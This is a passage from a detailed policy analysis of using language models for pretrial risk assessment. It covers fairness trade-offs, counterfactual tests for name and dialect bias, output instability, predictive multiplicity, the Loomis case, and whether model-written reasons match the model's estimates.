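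Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. With a PPV of 90 percent and an FNR of 10 percent, the false positive rates in the table would be 10 and 4 percent, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 23. No existing pretrial tool is close to that accurate.

### The case for equal error rates

People who favour equal error rates focus on defendants who do not reoffend. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score.

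Chouldechova showed that if a flag brings a fixed extra penalty, the racial gap in the average penalty among people who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If every flagged defendant spent 30 days in jail and everyone else went home, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 13 days in jail and white defendants 7. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Their odds of a false flag were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, charge and prior offences.

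The main difficulty is that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the group with a base rate of 50 percent, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people with no new arrest. Suppose police then arrest another 500 people from that group for trivial offences, and the tool flags none of them and none are arrested again. The false positive rate drops from 40 to 20 percent, but the same 200 people are still in jail because of a wrong prediction.

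Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that, in general, accurate estimates will produce different error rates when the spread of risk differs between groups. A designer who forces the rates to match may have to treat some low-risk people as high-risk, which is a strong argument against making equal error rates a target. The gap still matters because it measures how much more often wrong predictions harm one group, and a county can ask whether an equally accurate tool would reduce it.

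### The case for a single threshold

The alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. The formula for choosing a threshold compares the harm of a missed offence with the harm of a needless detention, so if neither harm depends on the defendant's race, the threshold should not either.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the downside of departing from a single risk threshold for all defendants. They built their own model of violent rearrest from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants and simulated rules that each detained 30 percent of them. Under each fairness requirement, the best rule used different thresholds for Black and white defendants.

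| Requirement | Detainees a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Equal false positive rates | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10 percent | 4 percent |

These figures are rough. The researchers kept people who had either two years of follow-up or a violent arrest within two years. This rule resembles the one behind ProPublica's error and may have inflated the rate of violence. They also assumed that every detention does the same harm and every violent crime is equally serious.

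The single threshold also left large racial gaps, detaining 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no new violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Whether avoiding a 7 percent increase in violent crime justifies these gaps is a moral question.

Calibration also does not rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20 percent of each group reoffend, and the threshold for detention is a 30 percent risk. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20 percent. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the only defendants detained are the Black defendants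 scored at 40 percent. To detect this, a county has to check how well the scores separate higher-risk from lower-risk people within each group, for example by calculating a separate AUC for each group.

Accurate estimates may also require facts that a fairness policy would exclude, such as a defendant's sex. ProPublica found that, among defendants with high COMPAS scores, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

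American law makes different thresholds for different races hard to defend. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts presume that government decisions based explicitly on race are suspect, though a government can sometimes justify them. The Constitution also does not require equal error rates. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses *Washington v. Davis*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court held that a law's unequal effect on different races is relevant but not enough on its own to make the law invalid. Some states go further, including California, which has detailed legislation on checking its prediction tools against group measures.

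### When the base rates are in doubt

These arguments all rely on recorded base rates, but unequal policing can create or widen a difference between the groups' recorded rates. Suppose both groups in the worked example actually reoffend at 50 percent, but police catch every reoffender in the first group and only three in five in the second. The recorded rates will be 50 and 30 percent, and the measures will conflict, even though the true rates are equal and a tool could in principle meet every fairness condition.

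Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", not bias in the assessment. This is a reasonable defense of COMPAS as a predictor of arrest, but it is less helpful to a judge deciding whether to jail someone. A judge who relies on the score may pass on the effects of unequal policing.

However, equalising the error rates would not correct for unequal policing, because those rates are calculated from the same records. Chouldechova accepts that uncaught reoffenders could undermine her findings, and cites figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a common response, which is to predict only arrests for violent crimes, but this may not solve the problem. In the police records that Fogliato and colleagues studied, a violent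 offence known to police was less likely to lead to an arrest if the offender was Black. A county therefore cannot assume that better records would shrink the gap.

### Judging a score by its consequences

Another view is that error rates matter less than what officials do with the score. Chouldechova points out that federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment partly to decide who gets help, so a high score can be an advantage. If Broward County had used COMPAS that way, the same table would have supported a complaint of bias against white people, because those who went on to reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have low scores and so would have missed out on help.

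A county cannot remove the conflict between the measures while base rates differ, but it can make a wrong flag less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention community supervision and services that reduce reoffending as alternatives to detention. If a flag leads to a reminder call instead of 30 days in jail, false positive rates of 45 percent for one group and 23 percent for another are a much smaller injustice.

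The weakness of this approach is that consequences are hard to guarantee. Broward County used a scale meant for probation and parole to help decide who stayed in jail before trial, and another county could do the same with a score bought to plan support. Vendors could also promise mild consequences to avoid every other test.

For detention decisions, calibration within each racial group seems the minimum, because a judge who reads "40 percent" needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A county should also report false positive rates by race and what happens to people who are flagged, since the burden on each group depends on both.

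### What changes with a language model

Chouldechova's identity applies to language models, however they reach their predictions, because it uses only four counts: correct and wrong flags, and correct and wrong decisions not to flag. We can illustrate this by dividing the 1,000 past defendants in the county's test into two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
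| People with a new arrest | 125 | 75 |
| Flagged | 125 | 75 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 50 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| False negative rate | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| False positive rate | 20 percent | 11 percent |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have a new arrest, but among people with no new arrest, those in group A are almost twice as likely to have been flagged as those in group B. A better prompt might change which measure is unequal, but it could not equalise all three. If a vendor claims that a model equalised them in a population like this, the county should suspect a mistake in the test or a sample too small to show the difference.

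A language model makes unfairness harder to find. Anyone can read the PSA's nine factors, see that race is not among them and ask what each one contributes. A language model that reads case files has no such list of factors. Staff can delete the box for race, but the model may still infer race from names, addresses and descriptions. The county would therefore have to judge fairness mainly from the model's results.

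Written assessments can also leave the threshold unclear. If a model describes one defendant as "a significant concern" and another as "manageable with supervision", nobody can calculate a false positive rate until someone decides which phrases count as a flag. The model might also start using "high risk" at 30 percent for one racial group and 40 percent for another, creating different thresholds by race that no official had approved. To check, the county can ask for both a percentage and a label in every test case, then compare where each label begins for each group. It would be safer still to ask only for the percentage and apply the county's threshold outside the model.

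A language model's estimates could also be calibrated yet discriminatory, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe, even if nobody intended it. If files from one neighbourhood contain little detail, the model may give everyone from there a similar, middling risk estimate. Those estimates could be right on average without showing which people are safe to release.

### Evidence from housing case notes

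Giving a model more text can also help. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied 471 homeless clients of a nonprofit outreach organisation. They compared a random forest with Llama models, which read each client's recorded facts as text, with or without a summary of outreach workers' notes. They trained some of the Llama models on past outcomes. All the models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, from remaining on the street to permanent supportive housing.

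Their main fairness measure is the gap between how often a model correctly identifies the people in a group who reach a given outcome and how often it does so for everyone who reaches that outcome. This gap is closely related to a gap in false negative rates. The table gives the average and largest gaps across groups defined by race and sex.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
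| Random forest, recorded facts | 61 percent | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 70B, untrained, recorded facts | 23 percent | 1 point | 11 points |
| Llama 70B, trained, recorded facts | 70 percent | 7 points | 21 points |
| Llama 70B, trained, facts and notes | 69 percent | 2 points | 10 points |
| The same, with the strongest predictor emphasised in the prompt | 69 percent | 6 points | 47 points |

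With the notes, the trained Llama model was more accurate than the random forest and more even across groups. The gain in accuracy came from using a trained language model, since the version without notes was slightly more accurate still. The notes reduced the gaps between groups. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which rule out meeting several fairness conditions at once but allow a model with better information to improve on several measures.

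A county should not look at fairness measures alone. The untrained model, for example, had the smallest average gap in the table because it did badly for nearly everyone.

The last row matters most for a county that plans to adjust its prompt. Lee and colleagues told the model that the strongest predictor of outcomes had been the best housing a client had reached before 2019. Accuracy did not change, but the largest gap rose from 10 points to 47, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed. They suggest that past housing reflects unequal access, so emphasising it can bring back an old bias.

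The study shows what can happen, but it is too small to show what usually happens. The models were tested on about 70 people, so the difference between 69 and 70 percent accuracy is roughly one person. There were about four men for every woman among the clients, so the results for one or two women could have changed the largest gap substantially. Differences between racial groups were generally smaller than those between men and women. The notes were also short and heavily redacted, and Lee and colleagues warn that longer, more narrative notes, as police reports often are, might introduce biases that these did not. The best versions of the models had also been trained on local outcomes, while the county proposes to use a model without such training.

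The county therefore has to measure error rates by group on its own files, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the decision the score informs. In the invented example, its 1,000 files would be enough to detect the 9-point gap in false positive rates, because the margin of error is about 5 points. For false negative rates, which depend on only 200 people who were arrested again, the margin is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about eight times as many files.

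## Testing whether names, dialect and wording change the answer

Error rates by group show how often a model is wrong about each group, but not which details in the case files led to the mistakes. To look for those details, staff can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one detail of a case, such as the defendant's name, keep the rest the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

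Names and wording are a much bigger problem for language models than for points-based tools. Changing a name cannot change a PSA score, because a name is not one of its factors, but the name, the officer's choice of adjectives and anything the defendant said can all affect a language model's estimate.

### Running the test on case files

The county could start with these swaps.

| Detail | First version | Second version |
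|---|---|---|
| Name | A name more common among white Americans | A name more common among Black Americans |
| Quoted speech | The defendant's statement in standard English | The same statement in African American English |
| Wording | "Missed one of five hearings" | "Attended four of five hearings" |
| Source of an opinion | "A senior psychologist considers him low risk" | "A trainee considers him low risk" |
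| Control | The original file number | A different file number |

A changed answer is a fault only if the swapped detail should not matter. A county might reasonably want a psychologist's opinion to count for more than a trainee's, so it should decide before the test which details are irrelevant. Staff also have to make each swap throughout the file, since a name may appear in the police report, the criminal record and the notes.

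Any single name has associations of its own, such as age or class, so a test needs several names per group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend this, along with comparisons on the same case with the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on medical cases. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 69 would have looked significant by chance alone. But their smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so "no significant difference" may only mean that a test was too small to detect one.

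### Separating an effect from random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same file because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this with 16 invented medical cases. They ran each case ten times through Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared every pair of runs. The model's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for whether to send a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

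If 8 percent of answers change when the county swaps names, that may therefore be no more than the model's ordinary variation. But a rate close to that level does not show that names have no effect either. Let p be the chance that the model flags a defendant under one name and q the chance under another. With one run for each name,

expected share of changed answers = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

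The part in square brackets adds up how often two runs would disagree under each name. Suppose the model flags a borderline defendant in 30 percent of runs under the first name and 40 percent under the second. Two runs on the same file would disagree 42 percent of the time under the first name and 48 percent under the second, an average of 45 percent. If the name changed between runs, they would disagree 46 percent of the time. A 10-point increase in the chance of being flagged therefore adds only one point to the rate of disagreement.

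The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose the model's answer changes in 40 of the county's 1,000 files, and in 30 of those it flags the defendant only under the Black-associated name. If names had no effect, the split would be about 20 to 20, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests. The county asks the model for percentages, so it can also compare the average estimate under each name.

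Running each version of every file once is enough to test whether the answers shift in one direction overall. Testing whether a name changes the answer for a particular defendant takes repeated runs of both versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order, so that any change in the service partway through affects both.

They also recommend testing with the settings the real system will use. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Setting it to zero removed all variation in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they used through an outside company's service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons.

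### Dialect in criminal cases

The best-known evidence of harm in a criminal setting concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in different dialects. They gave 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning in both dialects, and others differed in content, as real speech does.

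In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. They also chose the death penalty for first-degree murder more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the stereotypes behind these results. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked about them openly, but all negative when dialect was the only clue.

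A test that only asks a model about race would therefore have missed the problem. But the models were given only a short text for each speaker, so dialect may have affected their answers more than it would have if they had also been given a charge and a criminal record. All 12 models are also old now.

Newer models still show the stereotypes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that models linked the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", but it measured probabilities inside the models, not their decisions. Neither study had models give a verdict or estimate the risk of rearrest, so neither shows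 that current models would still convict more often.

Comparing people side by side seems to make the bias stronger. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence and aggression. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were written in the two different dialects. The gaps in ratings were larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking defendants by comparing them in pairs, as researchers did with the drug arrests in Washington, DC.

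A police report may quote the defendant at length, and Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that people in the justice system make mistakes when transcribing African American English. The county could have a fluent speaker reword such passages without changing their meaning, have a second speaker check them, and compare the model's estimates for the original and reworded versions.

### Names, credentials and framing

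Tests with names have found smaller effects. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on invented cases from ten fields. They changed names or other signs of identity, the prestige of a source, or the framing of a fact, such as "95% survived" instead of "5% died". In criminal justice, 3.7 percent of decisions changed with identity, 2.8 percent with the source and 1.8 percent with framing. All three rates are below the roughly 5 percent of decisions that changed when they altered only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym. In finance, 23 percent of decisions changed with the source and 20 percent with framing.

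The criminal justice result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from about 110 comparisons, so 3.7 percent is about four changed answers, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent. The cases may also have been too easy. In one, the model had to choose between a diversion programme, probation and prison for a first-time offender with a steady job and two grams of marijuana. If a model would choose diversion for almost anyone in that position, changing the name would rarely change its answer, even if names affect its answers in harder cases.

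Basu and Chakraborty found more changes in 300 cases they built from the COMPAS records, using real charges, ages and criminal histories. They tested only GPT-5.2 on these cases.

| Swap | Cases | Changed answers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or race | 200 | 7.5 percent | 5 to 12 percent |
| Source of the risk assessment | 50 | 14 percent | 7 to 26 percent |
| Framing as reoffending or rehabilitation | 50 | 16 percent | 8 to 29 percent |

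One suggested explanation is that real case details contain more social signals than invented ones. That may be right, but the comparison is between one model's result on the COMPAS cases and the average of 11 models on the invented ones. The name result could also be ordinary variation. The evidence is stronger for the source and the framing, though those figures come from only seven and eight changed answers. The rates also count changes in both directions, so they do not show whether Black defendants did worse.

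*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that demographic details affected urgency ratings more when the call was ambiguous. The study used 15 pairs of emergency calls that differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Eleven models rated each call's urgency from 1 to 5, in English and Mandarin, with 30 repeats. For six violent incidents in progress, such as a stabbing, ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.015 levels. For the nine more ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average difference was 0.207. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

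Some effects ran opposite to what a stereotype would suggest. Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the urgency of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered the urgency of the call about the man near the monument by 0.23. Describing a man who followed the caller home as Black lowered the urgency by 0.22 levels in English. An error in that direction could harm the caller by delaying help.

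For the county, an average over all 1,000 files could hide the problem, because most may be clear cases in which no name would change the result. Staff should therefore report the changes separately for defendants close to the threshold for a flag.

### Why the result depends on the cue

Tests of the same model can point to opposite racial biases depending on how the prompt indicates race, yet researchers often treat names, dialects and explicit statements of race as interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared such cues using 14.8 million prompts. Three models, including GPT-5.2, answered questions about health, salaries and the law from users whose race was indicated by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model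 and topic, at least one cue suggested an advantage for Black users while another suggested a disadvantage. In 32 percent of cases, an audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference.

Some cues barely signal race to a model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99 percent of the time from an explicit label, 9 to 36 percent from names, depending on the list, and 10 percent from dialect. A test that finds no effect of names may therefore show only that the model did not connect those names with a race.

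Cues to race also change other things about a question. Translating it into African American English, for example, changes its grammar and reading level. One small model, OLMo2-7B, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models. A defendant can therefore be worse off because of how he speaks even if the model has not identified his race.

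Explicit labels can make a model more biased. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, showed more bias when told that someone wrote in a dialect than when shown the person's writing. The county should test every cue that appears in its files and report each result separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

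### Removing race and forbidding discrimination

Deleting the race field leaves other clues to race in the text and has no consistent effect. Mallari and colleagues found in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* that stating race made GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 more accurate for Hispanic defendants but made Mistral NeMo less accurate. The county should still remove names and quoted speech before the model reads a file, because the PSA uses neither and predicts about as well as other tools.

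Another remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Mallari and colleagues added an instruction to ignore protected characteristics and to treat discrimination as illegal. Earlier researchers had tested the technique only on a Claude model, where it reduced bias. With GPT-4o, accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. With Mistral NeMo, accuracy rose for white defendants and fell for Black defendants. With Llama 3.2, the number of people predicted to reoffend fell sharply, and accuracy fell in almost every version of the test. The instruction also led to more refusals, which were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

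The collapse shows why a counterfactual test is not enough by itself. A model that predicts "no" for everyone will pass, because changing a name never changes its answer, even though its predictions are useless.

Instructions can also fail. The dispatch prompt instructed models to rate calls "based solely on the nature and circumstances of the incident", but religious dress still changed the ratings. Kondapally and colleagues found that prompts often reduced dialect bias, but did not do so reliably from one run to the next. Further training on matched pairs of tweets worked better for some traits when the model received one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

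Mallari and colleagues also found that adding a photograph changed predictions, even when it was a placeholder that showed neither race nor gender. They concluded that the presence of an image was enough to affect the models. But they told the models to act as a judge only in the photo tests, because GPT-4o usually refused to answer without that instruction. The instruction could account for some of the change. The county can avoid this kind of doubt by using the same prompt wording in both versions.

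### Extracting facts for a fixed rule

A more promising remedy is to have the language model fill in a short form and let an ordinary program make the decision by applying a fixed rule to the answers. For criminal cases, Basu and Chakraborty's form recorded the type of charge, its severity, the prior record and the strength of the evidence. They tested nine models this way. The table shows six, with results from all ten fields combined.

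| Model, tested February 2026 | Answers changed, model decides | Answers changed, fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 percent | 6.2 percent |

Seven of the nine models improved. GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. The method also did badly in education cases, where framing changed none of the decisions when the models decided directly, but changed 16 percent when they filled in a form about matters such as a student's fit with the programme.

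A form works best when its questions have definite answers. A name is much less likely to affect the model's answer to "How many prior convictions?" than its answer to "How strong is the evidence?" If the county had the model extract only the PSA's nine factors, staff could check each one against the record. But the rule would then use nothing else in the file, and the additional text was the main reason to consider a language model.

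The study also measured only whether answers changed, not whether they were right, so a rule that gives everyone the same bad answer would score zero.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even if no irrelevant detail affects a tool, its answer about a particular person may be arbitrary, because an equally accurate model could give that person a different prediction. This problem, called predictive multiplicity, affects the older tools too, since their developers could often have chosen other weights that worked as well.

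*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) draws on records from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts to predict whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. The researchers built new points-based models rather than testing variants of RisCanvi itself, and kept 78 that had similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. They compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

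Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time, although their weights differed considerably. All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of people. For the other 30 percent or so, who were mostly close to the threshold, the result depended on which model the prison used. The models disagreed much less than the most their accuracy would allow, and studies of the COMPAS records have often found more disagreement. But a prisoner among that 30 percent could fairly ask why the prison had chosen a model that counted against him.

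Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, so that the system flags someone only if every model does. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Of 1,000 people like those released in 2019, about 290 would return to prison. Compared with the researchers' basic scoring model, the policy would wrongly flag about 108 fewer people but miss 41 more who reoffend. It is better for anyone who thinks missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

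Part of the benefit may simply come from offsetting a skew in the training data. For the most recent years, the data included people who had returned to prison but not those who had stayed out, because five years had not yet passed. About 55 percent of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29 percent in the test data. Models trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and raising the threshold on a single model might correct much of that.

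### Arbitrariness in a language model

Once a prison chooses a points-based model, two prisoners with the same facts get the same score. A language model can give different answers to the same facts even after the prison has chosen it. In the medical tests, two runs of the same model on the same case agreed between 76 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison with RisCanvi, but repeated runs of some language models disagreed more often than Singh and Castillo's 78 models disagreed with one another. The disagreement was again concentrated in contested cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision.

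Differences between models and settings can be much larger. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, between 6 and 93 percent of responses gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose, depending on the configuration. Some of that range may come from software and prompt format, but a county has to choose those too. A supplier's update can later change the answers again without any decision by the county.

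Repeating each case removes only some of the disagreement, which fell by 39 percent when Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority answer from five runs. If a model flags a defendant in half of its runs, the majority answer is still equally likely to go either way. Averaging the model's percentage estimates from a fixed number of runs would be better, because the judge could see when a defendant's estimate was close to the threshold.

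The lowest-risk policy does not work well for repeated runs. A defendant whom the model flags in 90 percent of runs would be flagged in all ten of a set of ten only 35 percent of the time, so the result would depend heavily on how many runs the county did. The policy makes more sense for a small set of prompts that the county has fixed in advance and found to be equally accurate. The county could average several runs of each prompt and use the lowest average, after measuring on past cases how many more reoffenders this would miss.

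## Examining the reasons given and the defendant's means of challenge

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores for three kinds of risk, all of them high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

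Eric Loomis's appeal led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because the company behind the tool kept its method secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that a judge who also weighed other factors could still give an individual sentence. On secrecy, it noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could have checked those answers and argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong. But he could not find out which answers mattered or how COMPAS turned them into a score.

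The ruling lets judges consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk people from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and set conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds supervision unsafe has often in effect chosen prison. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

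Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry these warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
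- Its developers designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate but the same for every defendant, so they cannot help a judge spot a wrong score. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

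Courts sometimes grant access to a secret tool. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a 2021 federal case in New York, an expert witness could examine COMPAS under strict confidentiality terms. Nguyen and colleagues note that such access requires a judge's order and must fit the case's timetable. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that companies should not be able to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants, since a court can order the defence to keep them confidential.

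### Secrecy and wrong entries in COMPAS

The expert in *Flores* was the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that secrecy is most harmful when an entry is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had denied him parole. He knew which entry was wrong but could not show that it had affected his score.

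Long forms make such mistakes more likely. If each of COMPAS's 137 items had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 75 percent of forms would contain at least one error and 40 percent would contain two or more. For the PSA's nine factors, the chance of at least one error would be about 9 percent.

Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward County records who had long histories of violence but very low violence scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1 out of 10. According to Northpointe's documentation, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score, so the researchers suspect that some entries were missing or incorrect. They could not confirm this because they had neither the completed questionnaires nor the formula.

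Even the published description of the formula may be wrong. It implies that each extra year of age lowers the underlying score by the same amount, but the lowest scores at each age follow a curve rather than a straight line. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica therefore misjudged the effect of age when it reported that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar records. Their reconstruction of the formula relies on assumptions that only the company could check, so the dispute is unresolved.

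One proposed solution is to use simple, published scoring rules, which predict about as well as COMPAS. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) describes one method from Rudin's group, CORELS, which sorts people into "buckets" with similar past offenders. Anyone can inspect the data and use the code for free. Rudin has a professional stake in such models, but her argument does not depend on hers being the best. Companies' need to recover development costs, the usual defence of secrecy, is a weak reason for it when researchers will build similarly accurate tools for free.

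Publishing a scoring rule does not prevent people from entering the wrong data. In California, someone using a simple scoring system entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. A defendant has no reason to report an error in his favour, so prosecutors need to check the entries too.

### Correcting a published score

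The 22-year-old in the PSA example had 7 points for the risk of a new arrest, which gave him a score of 5 out of 6. Three of those points were for another open case. Suppose a court had dismissed that case a week before his arrest, but the database still listed it as pending. His lawyer can bring the dismissal order to the hearing and show the judge both that the entry is wrong and how much it changes his scores. When the lawyer subtracts the 3 points, 4 remain, which the PSA's conversion table turns into a score of 3. His points for failure to appear drop from 4 to 3, but his score for that risk stays at 4.

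The lawyer can also attack the rule itself, for example by asking why an unproven charge should count for more than a conviction. But the lawyer cannot add a fact that has no row in the table. The judge has to consider such facts separately, and a score does harm if the law prevents this. WWNO (2025), a New Orleans public radio station, reported on a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana who used a wheelchair, had a clean disciplinary record and had taken anger management classes. Two months before his parole hearing, a computerised system rated him a moderate risk. Under a new state law, that rating made him ineligible for parole, and correcting an entry would not have helped him if every entry was right.

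### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could take such facts into account and mention them in its reasons. The county's model might write that a defendant has missed two hearings but now has a steady job and lives with his parents. Such reasons look much more informative than a COMPAS bar chart, but they may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they may not match what produced the estimate.

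If the county asks for the percentage before the written reasons, the reasons cannot have produced the percentage. Asking for the reasons first lets them influence the percentage, but the rest of the file can also influence it, including details the reasons leave out.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking for reasons made models less accurate, and others in which the same model gave different explanations for the same input. The county therefore has to test the model's accuracy and calibration with the same request for reasons that it plans to use in court.

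### Whether stated reasons match the estimate

The most relevant evidence, from a parole study by Laqueur and Copus, is discouraging. GPT-5's predictions were relatively accurate, but the justifications it gave did not reliably explain them.

Research on other tasks is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then guessed how each model would answer for a profile that differed in one or two facts, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is

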